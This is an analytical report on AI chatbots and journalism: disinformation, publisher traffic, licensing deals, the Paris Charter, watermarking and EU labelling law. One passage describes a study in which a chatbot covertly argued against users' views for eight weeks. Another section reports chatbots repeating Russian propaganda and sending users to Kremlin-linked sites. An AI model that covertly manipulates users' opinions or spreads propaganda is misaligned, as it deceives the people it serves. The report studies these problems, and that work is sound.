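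The 33%, 18% and 16.6% figures measure different things, so they don't show an improving trend. NewsGuard counted repeated falsehoods, ISD counted citations, and the July researchers counted answers that might help a propagandist. Policy Genome asked six chatbots seven questions about Russian propaganda narratives, such as whether the Bucha massacre was staged, and found that the likelihood of disinformation varied with the language of the question, Euronews reported.

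### Publishers' traffic and licensing deals

Even an accurate chatbot answer can hurt the newspaper it came from if the reader doesn't visit the newspaper's site. In a Reuters Institute survey of 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. The chatbot figure is low partly because only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news. It works out to about 44% of those users who say they click through regularly, so the survey doesn't show that chatbots have ended visits to publishers.

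People may overstate how often they click, however. A Pew Research Center study published in July 2025 tracked the browsing of 900 American adults. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and a link inside the summary in 1%. When it showed no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

If every search produced a summary, websites would lose nearly half their clicks as the click rate fell from 15% to 8%. In March 2025, when Pew collected its data, about 18% of searches did. If those searches would otherwise have produced clicks at the usual rate, the overall loss was about 8%. That is doubtful, because Google tends to summarise answers to questions, and people may be less inclined to click on results for those searches anyway. The figures also cover all websites, not just news publishers, and the loss grows as summaries become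 more common.

Chatbots send some readers to other sites, though not always to good journalism. They directed at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025, according to Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026). That averages about 400 visits per site per day, a modest audience for an international broadcaster such as RT.

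Publishers disagree about how to recover the income they lose. Le Monde signed a deal with OpenAI in March 2024 that promised it several years of additional revenue, and links to its articles when ChatGPT drew on them. Its chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, has defended such agreements. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used millions of its articles without permission to build competing products. It later licensed its work to Amazon.

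Publishers have the most reason to accept a deal if a chatbot can easily do without any one newspaper. A publisher that refuses then loses the fee and the links, while the chatbot answers from a competitor's report. Publishers would have more bargaining power if they all refused together, but each has a reason to accept a deal on its own. A lawsuit could avoid this problem, because a court ruling that AI companies must pay would also help publishers that never went to court. But the publisher that sues bears the cost and the risk of losing, which the New York Times can do more easily than a local paper.

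In a 2024 article, RSF urged publishers to demand "solid guarantees" of quality, pluralism and reliability from AI companies, as well as payment. Grimonpont complained the following year that publishers were signing deals without these guarantees. A deal that pays one large newspaper does not improve pluralism if the chatbot then favours that newspaper over those without a contract.

### Can a chatbot change what people think?

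Unlike a newspaper's front page, a chatbot can argue with its reader. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. By contrast, the campaign adverts that Simon and Altay cite barely moved voters.

A chatbot that quietly slanted its answers would have a harder time changing people's views than one that argued openly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Whenever a particular economic policy came up, a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of it. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

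If a third of a country's adults used a chatbot like this, and the effect were the same for all of them, average opinion on the policy would shift by about a third of a point. That could decide a very close referendum but would seldom matter otherwise. The effect might be larger on a subject that users raise every day or know little about. It might also be larger if the chatbot left stories out instead of arguing, since users can't dispute a story they never see.

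## What remedies have Grimonpont and RSF proposed, and would they work?

RSF's first remedy, aimed at newsrooms, was the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, a set of ten ethical principles it published with 16 partner organisations on 10 November 2023. The Charter is the only RSF remedy in which Grimonpont has a documented role. RSF published its later proposals in its own name, and other staff argued for them in public.

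### The Paris Charter

The drafting committee had 21 members from 13 countries when the project started in July 2023, according to WAN-IFRA (2023). By November it had grown to 32, including Stuart Russell and senior figures from Agence France-Presse and the broadcaster Arte. RSF reported that the committee agreed on the founding principles at its first working meeting on 22 August and developed them at later meetings. A rapporteur normally records such discussions and prepares drafts. GIJN lists Grimonpont separately from the 32 members, so the Charter is a better guide to what they could agree on than to his own opinions.

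Under the Charter, newsrooms should let journalistic ethics govern their use of technology, keep people in charge of editorial decisions and answer for everything they publish. They should be open about how they use AI, track where their material comes from and clearly separate authentic content from synthetic content. A newspaper that illustrated a flood with a generated picture, for example, would have to make clear that it was not a photograph. Software that recommends articles should preserve diversity. News organisations should also take part in governing AI, and defend journalism's ethics and finances when they deal with AI companies.

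The third principle is the most demanding. It calls for an independent evaluation of AI systems, involving journalism support groups, before newsrooms use them. The evaluation must "robustly demonstrate adherence to the core values of journalistic ethics".

WAN-IFRA, which had joined the working group to help win publishers over, declined to endorse the final text because of that principle, though it generally welcomed the ten points. Its chief executive, Vincent Peyrègne, called the prospects of the third section "unrealistic". He argued that publishers are legally responsible for what they publish, so they should choose their own tools rather than leave the decision to "an undetermined external body". Martha Ramos, who represented WAN-IFRA on the committee, said AI was changing too fast for prior evaluation.

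Ramos had a point, because companies often replace the model behind a product. A transcription tool that passes an evaluation in January may behave differently by March. Peyrègne's argument is weaker, because legal responsibility mostly matters after a mistake is in print, and an evaluation might catch the fault earlier. Newspapers that use the same tool could also share one evaluation. A narrower rule, limited to tools that write or select news, might have kept the publishers' support.

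It is unclear how many newsrooms have adopted the Charter. The European Federation of Journalists calls itself a signatory in *EFJ and 16 partners support Paris Charter on AI and Journalism* (2023), but most of the other partners are press freedom groups, training bodies and investigative networks. Boering (2023), in *Why the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism is important*, also names a European newspaper publishers' association as a partner, though it is not on GIJN's list of 16. Newsrooms adopt the Charter voluntarily, so it does not bind the people who run machine-written news sites.

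### Spinoza, a research tool for reporters

RSF also wants newsrooms to use AI. RSF and an alliance representing nearly 300 French news outlets built Spinoza, a research assistant for journalists who cover climate change. About 120 outlets took part, according to RSF's *SpinozAI*.

A reporter might ask Spinoza how to limit ice melt. The software first rewrites the question for each of its databases, so that it searches the collection of laws for regulatory measures, for example. A search algorithm finds the excerpts closest to the question, and a language model summarises the results from each database separately. Spinoza then merges the summaries, notes where the sources conflict and links to the originals. If the databases contain nothing relevant, it is instructed to report that, which is meant to stop the model from filling gaps with plausible inventions.

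Spinoza's first prototype rarely produced made-up information, but early testers complained that its answers contained little that was new or local. The team expanded the press database from 12,000 articles to 28,450, removed duplicates and had journalists help rewrite the model's instructions. Users later praised the tool for saving time, and one called it better than Google for finding figures. But RSF was evaluating its own project, and it did not publish an error rate or a comparison with reporters who worked without the tool.

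There was demand for something like it. In RSF's survey of 281 journalists in France, 45% already used generative AI at work, while 69% did not trust chatbots to provide reliable information.

Spinoza also helps explain WAN-IFRA's objection. The prototype ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the developers chose for its speed, quality and low cost. RSF now advises newsrooms to try several models and keep whichever performs best. That advice is sensible but hard to combine with the Charter's third principle, because every change of model would require another evaluation.

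### How marking synthetic content works

Good newsroom standards can't protect someone who comes across a forgery on Facebook. RSF's 2023 working paper discussed two technical aids for that situation, watermarking and provenance metadata.

Software can watermark text by using a secret key to split the vocabulary in half before a language model chooses each word, then nudging the model slightly towards one of the halves. Somebody with the key can later count the words from the favoured half. In 200 words written by a person there should be about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A count of 140 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten million texts.

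Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts, because a 20-word post written by a person would have at least 14 words from the favoured half by chance about 6% of the time. Rewriting also weakens the evidence. If somebody replaces half the words in the longer text, the number from the favoured half drops to around 120 or lower, and a detector set to catch that would wrongly flag about three in every 1,000 texts written by people. Image watermarks similarly hide a faint pattern in the pixels.

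Provenance metadata is a signed record attached to a file. A camera or editing program records who made the file, when and how, computes a digital fingerprint of the content, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and if somebody has altered the content, the fingerprint no longer matches. The signature does not prove that the scene was genuine, since somebody can photograph a fake image on a screen. Somebody can also delete the record.

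RSF conceded in 2023 that neither method helps when a forger uses a tool that adds no marks. Suppose 50 of 100 videos of a politician are synthetic and 40 of those carry a mark. Viewers can identify those 40, but ten of the 60 unmarked videos are also synthetic, and forgers probably made most of those ten.

Marks are now in wide use. Anthropic puts an invisible watermark in text from Claude models released after 2 August 2026 worldwide, according to Kovalchuk (2026) in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* Google uses its own watermark, SynthID, and supports C2PA, an industry standard for provenance metadata (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*).

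By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). The list did not include xAI, which makes Grok, or ElevenLabs, whose voice-cloning tool RSF had criticised for safeguards that users could easily bypass. The law applies to both companies whether or not they sign the code.

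It is less clear how well the marks survive. Kovalchuk points out that a screenshot, a format conversion or even resaving a file can break the chain of provenance. This is a bigger problem for metadata than for a text watermark, which stays in the words when copied. The EU code therefore asks companies to combine signed metadata with other marks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) reported experts' warnings that technical gaps and a lack of common standards could still undermine enforcement.

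### What EU law requires in late 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the systems' output in a form that software can read. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The delay did not cover the separate duty to label deepfakes, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, so both duties now apply. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

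The duty to label falls on "deployers", the organisations and people who use AI professionally. They must tell viewers that a deepfake is artificial, in a way that is noticeable without special tools. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Established media can rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify for this exception, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). A site that publishes machine-written news without any review does not qualify, although its operator may claim to have an editor.

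The law is poorly suited to the typical forger. The scammers who used Gabriel Mellqvist's face were acting for profit, so the same act today would require a label, but no fraudster will label a fake endorsement as AI-generated. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), someone who makes a deepfake in a purely personal capacity and shares it on social media has no duty to label it. The company behind the AI system must still mark the file.

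The duties formally apply to foreign propagandists if they intend a deepfake to reach people in the EU, but a fine does little to deter an anonymous operator in Moscow. They also cover open-source systems, though the authorities have little practical ability to enforce them against somebody who runs a modified model on a private computer.

Platforms are easier to find than forgers. The Commission doesn't treat a platform as a deployer if it only carries other people's content, and merely encourages it to preserve marks and labels, but platforms have separate obligations under the Digital Services Act. If Grimonpont is right that amplification does more harm than deliberate lying, regulators could achieve more by making platforms check who pays for an advertisement than by asking forgers to label their work.

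### RSF's seven recommendations

RSF had already argued in June 2024 that labels were not enough, because a deepfake can hurt someone even when everyone knows it is fake. It made seven recommendations to the EU:

1. Require AI systems that provide news to promote diverse and reliable sources.
2. Hold people and companies accountable for harmful deepfakes.
3. Give media outlets enforceable rights over the use of their work.
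4. Fund AI safety and independent evaluations.
5. Invest in trustworthy AI for news, including a language model based on European media data.
6. End the AI arms race through international cooperation.
7. Match the resources and powers of regulators to those of the industry.

RSF wants criminal penalties for people who intentionally publish deepfakes that cause harm "or are created without the consent of the individuals involved". The consent condition is too broad because it would cover satire, such as a deepfake of a minister mocking his own pension reform, made without his consent. RSF also wants AI companies to prevent harmful and non-consensual deepfakes. A company that faced penalties for letting one through would probably block jokes about politicians as well.

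The AI Act is more careful with satire, requiring a disclosure but letting the maker place it where it won't spoil the work, provided that viewers can easily recognise the satire. RSF could answer the objection by limiting the offence to deepfakes that deceive people and cause serious harm, with a separate offence for sexual deepfakes, which need not deceive anyone. The narrower offence would still cover the Mellqvist scam, but it would not make the scammers easier to identify, so it would work best against people who publish under their own names or leave a payment trail.

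The EU has since adopted part of what RSF wanted from AI companies. The Digital Omnibus bans systems designed to generate non-consensual intimate images, with a grace period that ended on 2 December 2026, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update enforcement begins as the Digital Omnibus reshapes the timeline*. The ban addresses the sexual deepfakes that have targeted women journalists, but not forged endorsements or invented political statements.

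Under the first recommendation, someone must decide which sources are reliable. RSF suggests using standards such as the Journalism Trust Initiative, which it launched. The initiative assesses how an outlet works, including how it discloses its ownership and corrects mistakes, and does not judge individual articles. This leaves less room for political favouritism, but a careful outlet can still be wrong, and a small one may lack the time to seek certification. RSF would also gain influence if the law favoured its standard.

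But chatbots and search engines have to rank sources, and their owners now do this largely in private. If the criteria were published, a newspaper could at least challenge them. It would be safer to recognise several competing standards, let outlets appeal and treat certification as one signal among many.

RSF wants publishers to know when AI companies use their work, to be able to refuse, and to be paid fairly. It suggests collective negotiations and possibly a tax on AI companies' revenue, with an independent body to distribute the money. This arrangement could pay local papers too small to interest OpenAI, unlike the separate deals that large publishers have signed. Dividing the money would be difficult. If the body paid by audience, popular tabloids would receive the most, and if it paid by quality, somebody would again have to judge which journalism is good.

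The proposals on the pace of AI are the most ambitious and the least developed. RSF wants AI to develop no faster than people's ability to control it. It wants AI companies to put 10% of their annual budgets toward international governance and oversight, and to spend a proportionate amount on safety for every dollar they spend on capabilities. RSF put the current ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending at a thousand to one, so even a cent per dollar would increase safety spending tenfold. But RSF does not explain how to measure control, or who could order a company to slow down. The EU also can't set the pace in the United States or China. RSF replies that an arms race is a losing strategy for everyone, which gives countries a reason to negotiate but not to slow down first.

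### RSF's fight against self-regulation

In 2024 RSF criticised the Council of Europe's new AI convention. The convention sets strict requirements for the public sector but lets states choose self-regulation for private companies, according to Digital Watch's *RSF urges countries adopting CoE's AI Framework to avoid self-regulation*. RSF objected that social media companies had a record of putting business before the public good. Vincent Berthier, not Grimonpont, argued for legal requirements.

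The next dispute was over the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is separate from the later code on labelling. RSF took part in the talks but left on 2 April 2025, after the third draft. It complained that the draft had no safeguards for the right to information and that the technology industry had too much influence, according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*. Berthier (2025) wrote that RSF would not be the "useful idiots" of AI self-regulation.

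Others shared these concerns. In *Not fit for purpose* (2025), the European Federation of Journalists and groups representing writers and literary translators called the same draft "industry-friendly". According to Eunews, politicians who had negotiated the AI Act complained that it had suddenly become entirely voluntary for companies to assess various risks to democracy and fundamental rights.

RSF said the process was "doomed to fail", but the Code went ahead and Google signed it that year. By leaving, RSF avoided endorsing a text it considered too weak, but it also gave up its chance to improve the final version from inside the talks.

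Public pressure may have worked better on Apple. In December 2024 RSF called on the company to withdraw an AI feature that summarised news inaccurately, and Apple suspended it a month later. RSF can't take all the credit, because the BBC had complained too. The demand was also much easier to meet than a limit on the pace of AI development, since it concerned one faulty product from a company that cared about its reputation.
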